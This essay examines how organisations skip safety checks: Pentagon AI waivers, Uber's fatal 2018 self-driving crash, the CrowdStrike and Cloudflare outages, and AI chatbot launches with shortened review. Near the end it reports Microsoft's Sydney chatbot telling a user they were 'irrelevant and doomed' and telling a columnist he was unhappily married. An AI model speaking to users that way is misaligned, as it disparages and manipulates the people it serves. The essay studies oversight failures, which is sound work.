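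After trials with two divisions, the Army announced in June 2026 that the network was moving from prototyping to delivery, with Anduril in charge of the common data system, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). By August the platform had more than 40 applications. In Axios's *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), Army leaders said that cybersecurity had shaped the platform from the beginning and that they had excluded suppliers who couldn't meet the security requirements. The first claim is hard to reconcile with Chiulli's memo, but excluding such suppliers would be a real improvement if the Army enforces the exclusion.

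The Navy's fast-tracked drone boats failed more visibly. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a Saronic boat had stalled during a test off California in July. A BlackSea Technologies boat then hit the Saronic boat's side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. In a separate test a few weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing the support boat's captain into the water. Reuters attributed both accidents to a mix of software failures and human error. The Pentagon paused a contract with L3Harris, which supplied control software for some of the boats.

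Tests are partly meant to expose failures like the collision, and it is better for a drone boat to hit another drone boat off California than a crewed ship in a war. The towing accident is more worrying because it endangered a person helping with the test. A programme can reasonably accept losing prototypes, but it still needs someone to check that the people around them are safe.

### Accepting more risk on purpose

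Hegseth made speed the general policy in November 2025. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", he said in a speech announcing the Warfighting Acquisition System. New "portfolio acquisition executives" would replace the officials who had overseen groups of programmes.

Acquisition risk is the danger that the Pentagon wastes money or buys something that disappoints, while operational risk is the danger that troops fight without what they need. With the MRAP, the Pentagon accepted more acquisition risk to reduce operational risk. But the distinction has limits, because a hidden defect becomes an operational risk when the weapon reaches the troops. Testing is how the military finds such defects before then.

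The reform is less one-sided than its slogan. According to GAO, the accompanying strategy allows the Pentagon to adjust test plans to a programme's size and type, and replaces the formal process for comparing alternatives before a purchase. That process is meant to settle disputes like the one over MRAPs and Humvees before money is spent. Officials may also create a new route that would use products already on the market to deliver linked sensors and weapons within 24 months. However, the strategy adds technology maturity plans as a check on middle tier programmes, which could address GAO's main complaint about them. In July 2026 the Pentagon was still implementing these changes.

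Hegseth went further for artificial intelligence in a strategy he issued on 9 January 2026 for the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War (2026). The strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The board can also take a problem to the deputy secretary.

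The law firm Holland & Knight lists the intended targets in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). They include rules on data sharing, contracting, hiring, testing and certification. They also include the "authorization to operate", which is an official's formal decision to accept the security risk of running software on military systems. Chiulli was the Army official responsible for such decisions when the command network memo was written. Under the new strategy, the Pentagon could treat a similar objection to an AI system as a barrier to remove.

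In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth called barriers in these areas, including testing, "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". This is fair when a test adds months and finds nothing, but nobody can know in advance which tests will do that. Under the strategy, a main criterion for future purchases is also that suppliers can deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release. The developer probably won't have tested a model on the military's data, networks and tasks before releasing it, even if it tested the model thoroughly in other ways.

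The board can waive only non-statutory requirements, not acts of Congress. Courtney points out in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper, that the 2026 defence act has its own binding requirements for AI, including cybersecurity frameworks and teams to assess models. But the limit does not protect many of the Pentagon's everyday checks, which come from its own instructions. For an AI system, the board could apparently waive parts of the 2020 instruction that requires cyber testing on every route, unless a statute separately requires the same test.

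A waiver from the board may sometimes be the right decision, as buying armour steel from more countries was for the MRAP. But a board with a mandate to remove barriers may grant waivers faster than anyone rechecks them, and they could accumulate as NASA's shuttle waivers did. An expiry date on each waiver would be a simple precaution and would hardly slow the first delivery.

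## Uber's self-driving car unit

The Pentagon can exempt its programmes from its own rules, but a private company can't waive a government's rules. In December 2016 Uber, the ride-hailing company, argued that government rules didn't apply to its self-driving cars, and it also moved the cars somewhere with fewer rules. On 18 March 2018 one of its self-driving cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car.

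Uber relied heavily on safety drivers, who were supposed to watch the road and take over when the software failed. Uber cited these drivers when it refused to apply for a permit in California, and its engineers counted on them when limiting the cars' emergency braking.

### From San Francisco to Arizona

Uber set up its Advanced Technologies Group in 2015 to develop self-driving cars. On 14 December 2016, the group began carrying passengers in San Francisco. That same day, the California Department of Motor Vehicles ordered it to stop until it had a testing permit. Twenty other companies, including Google, Tesla and Ford, already had permits, according to Fortune's *California Tells Uber to Halt Its Fleet of Self-Driving Cars* (2016).

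California defined an autonomous vehicle as one able to drive "without the active physical control or monitoring of a natural person". Uber argued that its cars fell outside this definition because they needed a driver and an engineer in the front seats. Anthony Levandowski, a vice president of the group, compared them to cars with Tesla's Autopilot. He told reporters that the regulation "doesn't apply to us", as quoted in Fortune's *Uber Fires Back at California DMV in Self-Driving Car Spat* (2016).

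The argument fits the wording, but it would have exempted almost every test car in the state, because an unfinished self-driving car always needs someone to watch it. California's permits at the time were for this kind of supervised testing.

A week after the launch, the California DMV revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars and invited the company to apply for a permit, according to Business Insider's *Uber caves after DMV gives its self-driving cars the death blow*. The Drive's *California DMV Revokes Registrations for Autonomous Uber Fleet* reported that Uber might have been back on the road in 72 hours with a permit. Uber took its cars off San Francisco's streets instead. The next day, the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) advertised "no special permits or licensing required" in the state.

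In 2015, Arizona's governor ordered state agencies to support self-driving tests. The main condition was that a licensed person authorised by the company had to monitor the car, according to the Department of Energy's *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation*. A second order, on 1 March 2018, required companies to file a written safety statement if they tested cars with nobody inside. Uber did not file one because it always had someone inside.

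### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's own data. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software. It had been driving itself for about 19 minutes when it approached Herzberg at about 9:58 p.m., just under the 45 mph speed limit. She was crossing from the left, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the software classified her:

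| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
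| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from how objects of that class usually move. It predicted, for example, that a vehicle would follow its lane. But whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the previous positions, so it treated Herzberg as a new object each time. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

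At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible. Avoiding her now required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the most Uber allowed the software to use. Uber had programmed the car to delay braking for one second in such an emergency, while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The car did not alert the operator when the delay began.

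When it ended, the software was allowed to brake hard only if that would prevent the crash entirely. Hard braking would not, so with 0.2 seconds left the car sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The one-second delay made the crash worse but probably didn't cause it on its own. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian, travelling at 19.3 metres per second. If it had braked at the full 7 metres per second squared from that moment, it would have hit her at √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22), or about 8 metres per second (18 mph). Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, and within that limit the car would still have hit her at over 30 mph. The software had lost far more time in the previous four seconds, when it repeatedly failed to predict where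 she was going.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber had arranged for this system to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes weren't designed to prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later ran 20 simulations of the crash with its system on, varying how Herzberg might have walked. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

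Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors. The car was travelling slightly above 43 mph, the top speed at which the system was meant to handle pedestrians. But when Thatcham Research, a British car-testing organisation, drove the same model at a dummy pushing a bicycle, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. Leaving Volvo's system on would very likely have made the crash less severe and might have prevented it.

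The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had a television show streaming on her phone throughout the trip. The NTSB found that she was looking down towards the phone for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, the last time from six seconds to one second before impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

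Vasquez told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", KTNV reported. Four nights later, a police officer driving the same car slowly along the road could see a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet away. The officer knew where to look, but a driver at 44 mph who saw her from half that distance would still have had almost five seconds to react.

### A company with no safety department

Uber's group had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department and no formal safety plan. It also lacked a safety management system, which is an organisation-wide method for finding risks, controlling them and checking that the controls work. The head of operations was also the safety manager but had no experience of managing safety. Nobody in the group did the kind of independent review that the Columbia investigators had wanted at NASA.

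Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people. One watched the road from the driver's seat, and the other recorded the software's mistakes on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to the driver. It described the change as an operational decision that let it put more cars on the road. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people. A second person might have spotted Herzberg, and would have made it much harder for the driver to watch television.

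Psychologists had known for decades that people are bad at monitoring machines that rarely fail. The NTSB cites research showing that people get worse at noticing an automated system's failures as the system improves. A team can reasonably use a human operator to catch faults that its tests missed, but this decline in attention makes the operator a poor substitute for earlier review. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode.

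Uber also had direct evidence of the problem. A camera in each car filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the footage, and usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber fired nine and retrained nine. With so few checks, the true number was probably much higher.

By the time of the crash, Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or about 560,000 miles. That is too few miles to judge the risk of fatal crashes, which are rare even with human drivers. But the record may have made the second operator look unnecessary, just as successful shuttle flights encouraged what Vaughan called the normalization of deviance. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, thought Uber's managers had become complacent too, because "everything was going so well".

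### Which checks might have worked

Several ordinary checks could have caught these faults before Herzberg stepped into the road.

| Fault | Missing check | Reason to think it would have worked |
|---|---|---|
| Software did not expect people to cross away from crosswalks | Independent review of hazards | Uber already trained its operators to expect such pedestrians, and they met them routinely |
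| Software discarded an object's previous positions | Test with someone pushing a bicycle across a closed road | The changing classifications would have appeared in the test data |
| Volvo's braking was off and Uber's was more limited | Safety case for the modified car | Uber would have had to show what replaced the braking it removed |
| One operator did two jobs | Risk assessment before the change | Reviewers would have asked who would notice a distracted driver |
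| Operator watched a phone | Live monitoring of the operator | Vasquez looked down for up to 26.5 seconds at a time |

Of the five measures, live monitoring is the most likely to have prevented the crash, because it would have worked even if nobody had found the software faults. Spot checks of old footage would have helped only if Vasquez had used her phone on earlier shifts, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked the footage. The risk assessment is the least certain to have helped, since reviewers might have accepted that the tablet made the second person unnecessary.

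California's permit, the check that Uber most openly refused, would probably have made little difference. It required trained operators, testing in controlled conditions beforehand, and crash reports. Uber gave its operators at least three weeks of training, partly on a closed course, so it could probably have qualified. California did not require a second operator. By March 2018 Uber was testing in San Francisco again, with the same software it used in Tempe.

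Pennsylvania, where the group had its headquarters, had no guidance on inattentive operators before the Tempe crash either. Since July 2018, its voluntary guidance has asked companies for a plan to deal with inattentive operators and, above 25 mph, for either a second operator or extra training for a lone one. The officials who wrote the guidance told the NTSB that the crash had strongly influenced it.

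### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test a week later. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it drove only a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph, with two people in each car. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor.

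The engineers removed the one-second delay and let the car brake hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe. The software now kept an object's previous positions and accounted for people crossing the road anywhere. The technical conflict with Volvo's emergency braking was real, but the two companies had solved it within nine months. Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should control the brakes, so Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on.

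Uber simulated the Tempe crash with software from September 2018 and found that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The engineers had spent months studying that crash, so a failure would have been alarming. The result is weaker evidence of how the software would handle a danger nobody had studied.

Uber also set up a separate safety department under a newly hired specialist and moved the training and operational safety teams into it, away from the developers. A full safety management system would take another four to five years. In August 2020 Uber promised to publish more safety information (Laing, 2020, *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*).

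Arizona changed much less. When the NTSB finished its report in November 2019, other companies could still test there just as Uber had. The board recommended that Arizona require an application with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and have experts review each application before issuing a permit.

### Who took the blame

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgement.

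The board says it does not assign blame, and IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019) quotes its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, calling the failures of the operator and the software "symptoms of a deeper problem". But the board's wording still puts the operator first and the company second. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, finds this inexplicable, because the board's own analysis had treated a loss of vigilance as the inevitable result of monitoring the car.

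The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the decision on charges to another county's attorney, Sheila Polk. Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, and the law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that she gave no further explanation. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family, according to Meyer (2019).

In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carried at least a year in prison. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, The Independent reported. If she completed probation, the court could reduce the felony to a misdemeanour.

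Longreads (2022) recommended Lauren Smiley's Wired feature about Vasquez, *'I'm the Operator'* (2022), as an account of how "powerful interests shaped her fate". *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether anyone in Vasquez's position can reasonably be expected to respond instantly.

An attentive driver would not have needed to respond instantly. Vasquez knew the rule against phones and broke it for much of the trip, so it seems fair to hold her partly responsible. Charging only her is harder to justify. Uber had already caught 18 other operators using their phones, and it had removed the colleague who might have stopped her. Had Uber replaced Vasquez before the crash, the new operator would also have been alone in the car, with Volvo's emergency braking switched off.

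## Fast update channels at CrowdStrike and Cloudflare

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, two American companies that protect other organisations' computers and websites, were much more careful than Uber's self-driving unit. Both tested new software and released it in stages, first to a few machines and then to more if nothing went wrong. But both also had a faster channel that reached every customer almost at once, which CrowdStrike used for what it called "content" and Cloudflare for "configuration". A mistake in content or configuration could do as much damage as a mistake in the software.

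The companies had a good reason for the fast channel, because attackers quickly exploit newly published vulnerabilities and a customer who waits days for protection may be attacked before it arrives.

### Two kinds of update at CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that runs on customers' computers and looks for signs of an attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can monitor everything that happens on the computer and is hard for attackers to switch off. But a fault in the kernel can crash the whole computer, which a fault in an ordinary application rarely does.

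CrowdStrike put each new version of the sensor through automated and manual testing, then installed it on its own computers before releasing it to early adopters and finally to everyone else, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind.

Rapid Response Content, the files that tell the sensor which behaviour to look for, skipped most of this process. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, told a U.S. House hearing in September 2024 that the company released 10 to 12 of these updates a day and sent each one to all customers in one session. Customers could not postpone them. Instead of staging the rollout, CrowdStrike relied on a program called the Content Validator, which automatically checked that each file had the right form.

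Meyers told Congress that these updates "are not code", which is technically correct. The distinction makes some sense if a program can safely handle any file it receives, because the worst a bad file can then do is make it miss an attack or raise a false alarm. The same reasoning could exempt from review anything that steers a program without changing its code, including the written instructions behind a chatbot. This reasoning holds only if the part of the program that reads the files has no serious bug, and the version of the sensor that CrowdStrike released in February 2024 had one.

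### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

The new version could detect attacks that abuse named pipes, a way for Windows programs to exchange data. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that content files for this feature could set conditions on 21 fields, but the sensor supplied values for only 20. The mismatch did no harm while the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, because the sensor did not need to look up the missing value.

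Several checks missed it:

| Check | Why it missed the mismatch |
|---|---|
| Automated tests, with 12 fixed cases | Every test file had a wildcard in the 21st field |
| Stress test on 5 March 2024 | The test content matched any possible value |
| Four releases to customers in March and April | All had a wildcard in the 21st field |
| Content Validator on 19 July | It assumed the sensor would supply 21 values |

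On 19 July CrowdStrike released a file with a real condition on the 21st field. The sensor held a list of only 20 memory addresses, one for each value, so it read a 21st entry from just past the end of the list. The number there was not a valid address, and Windows crashed when the sensor tried to read from it. A simple check on the length of the list would have prevented the crash, and CrowdStrike added one six days later.

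The validator confirmed that the file matched a written definition of the feature, but did not check whether that definition matched the sensor. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that CrowdStrike had relied on the validator instead of testing how such updates behaved on actual machines. Loading the file onto one ordinary Windows computer would very probably have exposed the fault, because the sensor failed the next time Windows notified it of activity on a named pipe.

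The stricter review of the sensor had not helped, because the bug had no effect for nearly five months. Microsoft's certification of the sensor had the same weakness, because its tests used the content files that existed at the time. When the committee asked in writing whether poor quality control had caused the outage, CrowdStrike said no and cited this certification. The answer is weak because Microsoft could not have tested a file that CrowdStrike had not yet written.

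Meyers testified that staff had followed the process, which had worked for over a decade. Nobody had asked for a waiver.

### The damage

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. In those 78 minutes it reached about 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). This was less than one percent of all Windows machines, but many ran critical services. Airlines cancelled 3,000 flights and delayed 11,800, hospitals cancelled operations, and emergency call centres had trouble taking calls, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Grill CrowdStrike on IT Outage and Cybersecurity Gaps*.

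Withdrawing the file did not fix computers that had already crashed. At first, someone had to restart each one by hand and delete the file. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July, and about 99 percent of its Windows sensors were back online a week later.

CrowdStrike's customers bore most of the risk of its fast channel, though they had no setting to delay its updates. One congressman at the hearing put their losses at over $5 billion. Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026) reports that the airline was still suing an insurer in July 2026 over a $5 million share of its losses.

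### Cloudflare's first warning

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, speeding up traffic and filtering out attacks. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) describes how the company released software at the time. New software went first to a site that only employees used, then to some non-paying customers, then to three test sites with a mix of customers, and finally to the whole network, which could take hours or days. Firewall rules, which tell the network what to block, skipped these stages and usually reached every machine within about two seconds.

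On 2 July 2019, a new Cloudflare firewall rule overloaded the company's processors around the world. The rule contained a badly written search pattern that made computers try a huge number of ways to match text. Even a simplified version of the pattern takes 23 steps to match three characters and 555 steps to match 22. Cloudflare's tests checked whether the rule caught attacks, but not how much processing it needed. The company lost about 80 percent of its traffic, and the outage lasted 27 minutes.

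Cloudflare had created the fast channel for emergencies, but its engineers were making a firewall change about every three hours. The change that caused the damage was a trial that would not have blocked any traffic. Surfing Complexity's *Contributors, mitigators & risks* (2019), an outside analysis, noted that sending the rule everywhere at once had made the damage worse. Cloudflare promised to release firewall rules in stages, while keeping the ability to send them everywhere at once in response to active attacks.

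That promise did not cover other kinds of configuration.

### November and December 2025

Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to judge whether a visitor is a person or a bot. Every few minutes, the company sends its whole network a new file listing the features (traits of a request) that the model should consider. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, explains that the company wanted fast updates because attackers change tactics quickly. The file normally listed about 60 features, and the software could accept up to 200.

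On 18 November engineers changed the permissions on the database that produced the file. The database then returned duplicate entries, the list grew past 200, and the software that routes traffic failed.

The engineers were updating the database gradually, but each file it produced still went to the whole network at once. The gradual update also made the problem harder to diagnose. Only the updated parts of the database produced bad files, so the network kept failing and recovering as good and bad files replaced each other, and the engineers first suspected an attack.

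According to Prince's timeline, the main disruption lasted about three hours, from 11:20 to 14:30 UTC, and some services took until 17:06 to recover. Cloudflare later put the duration at two hours and ten minutes. The company did not publish the share of traffic affected, but Prince called the outage Cloudflare's worst since 2019 and indicated that most core traffic had stopped.

The second outage, on 5 December, began with Cloudflare's response to an emergency. Researchers had disclosed a serious weakness in React, a widely used tool for building websites. Cloudflare wanted its firewall to inspect larger requests to catch attempts to exploit the weakness, so it started raising the size limit from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte through its gradual deployment system (Cloudflare, 2025). An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. The tool had no effect on customers, so the engineers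 decided to switch it off.

They switched it off through the global configuration system, which had no gradual rollout. The off switch was meant for faulty rules, and the engineers followed its standard procedure, but nobody had used it on this type of rule before. A years-old error in the older version of Cloudflare's software made the software look for a result that no longer existed. For about 25 minutes, websites that accounted for 28 percent of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors.

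Cloudflare sent out the urgent security fix carefully and the routine change instantly. It was already reviewing the global configuration system because of the November outage, but had not finished the improvements it thought would have limited the damage.

### How much speed the companies needed

The case for a fast channel is strongest when an attack is under way. In May 2019, for example, Cloudflare used its fast channel to protect customers against a serious weakness in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. But the changes that caused these four outages could all have waited at least a few minutes:

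| Outage | What the change was for | Why it could have waited | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, July 2019 | Trying out a firewall rule | The rule would not have blocked anything yet | About 80% of traffic, 27 minutes |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Collecting data on possible new attack methods | It was part of regular operations | About 8.5 million machines |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Refreshing the bot-detection file | The previous file still worked | Most core traffic, two to three hours |
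| Cloudflare, December 2025 | Switching off a test tool | The tool did not affect customers | 28% of web traffic, 25 minutes |

The bot-detection file is the least clear case, because delaying it would have made the model slightly worse at recognising new bots. That harm would have been small compared with losing most of the network.

In all three Cloudflare outages, the first automatic alarm went off about three minutes after the problem started. If Cloudflare had sent each change to a small part of its network and waited ten minutes, it would probably have seen the problem before most customers did. Alarms are less reliable when only a few machines are failing. The December fault also affected only customers with a particular combination of software and settings, so the first group would have had to include some of them. But a ten-minute wait is far shorter than the hours or days that a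 software release took in 2019.

The React fix is further evidence that urgent changes can be released in stages. Cloudflare chose the gradual system even though attackers were a real concern. Its recovery plan, *Code Orange* (2025), acknowledges that near-instant deployment is "rarely necessary".

The companies still need an emergency route, because ten minutes may matter a great deal when malicious software is spreading between computers. But someone should have to declare the emergency, because otherwise people will use the fastest channel for ordinary work, as Cloudflare's engineers did in 2019.

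### What the companies changed

CrowdStrike now tests each content update internally before releasing it to customers in stages. Customers can choose to receive updates early, when they become generally available, or later. Meyers told Congress that the July fault would now show up inside the company. This is believable because the faulty file would have crashed CrowdStrike's own Windows computers too.

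At the hearing, a congressman pointed out that Symantec, another security company, had crashed its customers' computers with a faulty update in 2007. Symantec responded by releasing updates gradually and adding an automatic way to restore a working system. Meyers said he didn't believe that treating content updates as code was standard in the industry, even in 2024.

Staging delays each update but does not have to reduce how many are released, because a company can start releasing one before the previous one has reached everyone. After the change, CrowdStrike was still releasing 10 to 12 updates a day, according to IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024).

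Meyers acknowledged that customers who choose to delay updates risk having out-of-date information about threats, and said CrowdStrike could not override their choice in an emergency. Customers are most likely to hold back updates on their most important systems, which are also attractive targets. Waiting protects those systems from CrowdStrike's mistakes but leaves them exposed to new attacks for longer.

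According to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025), customers can also lock a computer to one version of the content and set different schedules for test machines, workstations and critical systems. The sensor can now detect when a computer keeps crashing and switch it to a safe mode without anyone visiting it. This recovery feature may be as valuable as the staging, because withdrawing the file in 2024 did not repair the computers that had already crashed.

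Cloudflare has gone further in applying one process to everything. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced on 1 May that the recovery work was complete. A new system, Snapstone, releases configuration changes gradually, monitors the network's health and automatically reverses a change if problems appear. Teams could already stage changes, but each had to do a lot of work to set this up, so many didn't. Making gradual release the default probably does more for safety than telling engineers to be careful.

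Cloudflare says that internal configuration changes no longer go out instantly "in most cases". It also says the software would now reject the bad November file and keep using the previous one. If no usable file existed, the software would let traffic through without the bot check. Websites would keep running, but some bots would get through.

Cloudflare runs customers' own programs on one part of its network. Changes to that part reach free customers first and the most critical groups more slowly, so free customers bear more of the risk. The company started more than 50 releases there in one week.

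These accounts come from the companies that caused the outages, although CrowdStrike also hired two outside firms to review its code and procedures. Cloudflare's new engineering rules forbid the specific coding mistakes behind the November and December outages, and the company says the rules would have prevented both. It may be right, but like Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, this is weak evidence that the changes would prevent faults nobody has studied. Cloudflare had a smaller incident on 22 January 2026, partway through the work, when an automated configuration error made a router in Miami send out incorrect routing information.

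Cloudflare also had to make it easier for engineers to bypass its security systems in an emergency. During the 2019 outage, those systems locked engineers out of the tools they needed, and few had practised the emergency access procedure. The same problem slowed the repairs in 2025. Cloudflare has since built backup access to 18 key services, and on 7 April 2026 more than 200 employees practised using it.

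## AI products launched with shortened review

CrowdStrike staff followed a written procedure that had a gap. At AI chatbot companies, people have more often disagreed about whether a procedure applied to a launch, and sometimes about who had agreed to skip it. Managers have called a product an experiment, or an update too minor for the full process, much as NASA managers classed a loss of foam as an "action".

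The evidence for these cases varies a lot. Companies have admitted some of them, journalists have reported others based on employees' accounts, and the most disputed one rests largely on testimony in a lawsuit.

| Product | Date | What happened to the review | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early GPT-4 in Bing, India | 2022 | Microsoft ran a test without the joint safety board's approval | Microsoft's admission, after a denial |
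| Bard | March 2023 | A Google manager overruled a critical risk assessment | Press reports, partly disputed |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | OpenAI skipped the joint board on a false pretext | Testimony and allegations |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | OpenAI squeezed tests for catastrophic risks into a week | Press report, confirmed by an OpenAI employee |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Google released the model before its safety documentation | Google's admission |
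| GPT-4o update | April 2025 | OpenAI went ahead despite testers' doubts | OpenAI's admission |
| Grok's instructions | May 2025 | Someone circumvented code review | xAI's admission |
| Grok update | July 2025 | Unclear | xAI explained the fault but not the review |

### A chatbot test in India

OpenAI built the GPT models, and Microsoft, its main investor, put them into products such as the Bing search engine. In 2021 the two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before their first release. Microsoft described the process to the British government in October 2023. A model that crossed an agreed capability threshold triggered a review, for which staff documented its risks and what they had done about them. Microsoft then separately reviewed each product that used the model. Both companies wanted to sell the models, so the board was hardly independent,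 but it gave each company a chance to question the other's work.

Microsoft listed GPT-4 among the models that had gone through this process, but in 2022 it tested an early version on Bing users in India before the board approved it. Warren and Trahan (2024), two members of Congress, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that Microsoft at first denied this and admitted it only after a former OpenAI employee spoke out and journalists asked questions. They also asked Altman for a list of every time an OpenAI product had bypassed safety protocols.

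The test may have produced an early warning. On 23 November 2022 a user in India, Deepa Gupta, posted replies from a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney on the company's support forum. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen and that Gupta was "irrelevant and doomed". Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not confirm that the replies were authentic. Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, using earlier models, so the replies may not have come from GPT-4.

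In February 2023 Microsoft launched a GPT-4-based chatbot in Bing for a limited group of users. It told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he was not happily married. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence ‘In the Wild’*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, recounts that another executive, Yusuf Mehdi, had made the same case for testing products on the public.

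They were right that a few dozen testers cannot try everything that a million users will. But public testing is only useful if someone reads the results, and Gupta's complaint had been on Microsoft's own forum for more than two months before the launch. The service representative who answered it apparently didn't know what the chatbot was. OpenAI had also warned Microsoft about "inaccurate or bizarre" answers, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*.

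The joint board's approval probably wouldn't have prevented the episode in India. Microsoft put Bing's chatbot through many rounds of adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and it still misbehaved in much the same way. Limiting the number of exchanges in a conversation helped, because very long sessions confused the model. Testers could have discovered this in a lab by talking to the chatbot for a couple of hours, as Roose did. The known harm was small, mostly unsettled users and embarrassment for the company.

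### What the lawyers said about GPT-4 Turbo

The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023, is mainly about who authorised bypassing the safety board. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, testified that Sam Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", as Harrison Dupré reported in *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026).

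The court heard this in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing Altman and OpenAI of betraying the company's nonprofit mission. A book by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal had already told the story in outline. In Hagey's account, as summarised by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #12*, the model was GPT-4 Turbo and OpenAI's head lawyer denied saying any such thing. Piedmont Exedra reports that Musk's lawyer went further at the trial and alleged that Altman had released the model with no safety review.

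Most of these people have a stake in the dispute. Musk owns a competitor, xAI, and Murati now runs another AI company. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). That may well be true, but it has no bearing on what Altman told Murati about the lawyers. Murati's testimony is the best evidence available on this point because she gave it under oath and it fits the lawyer's reported denial.

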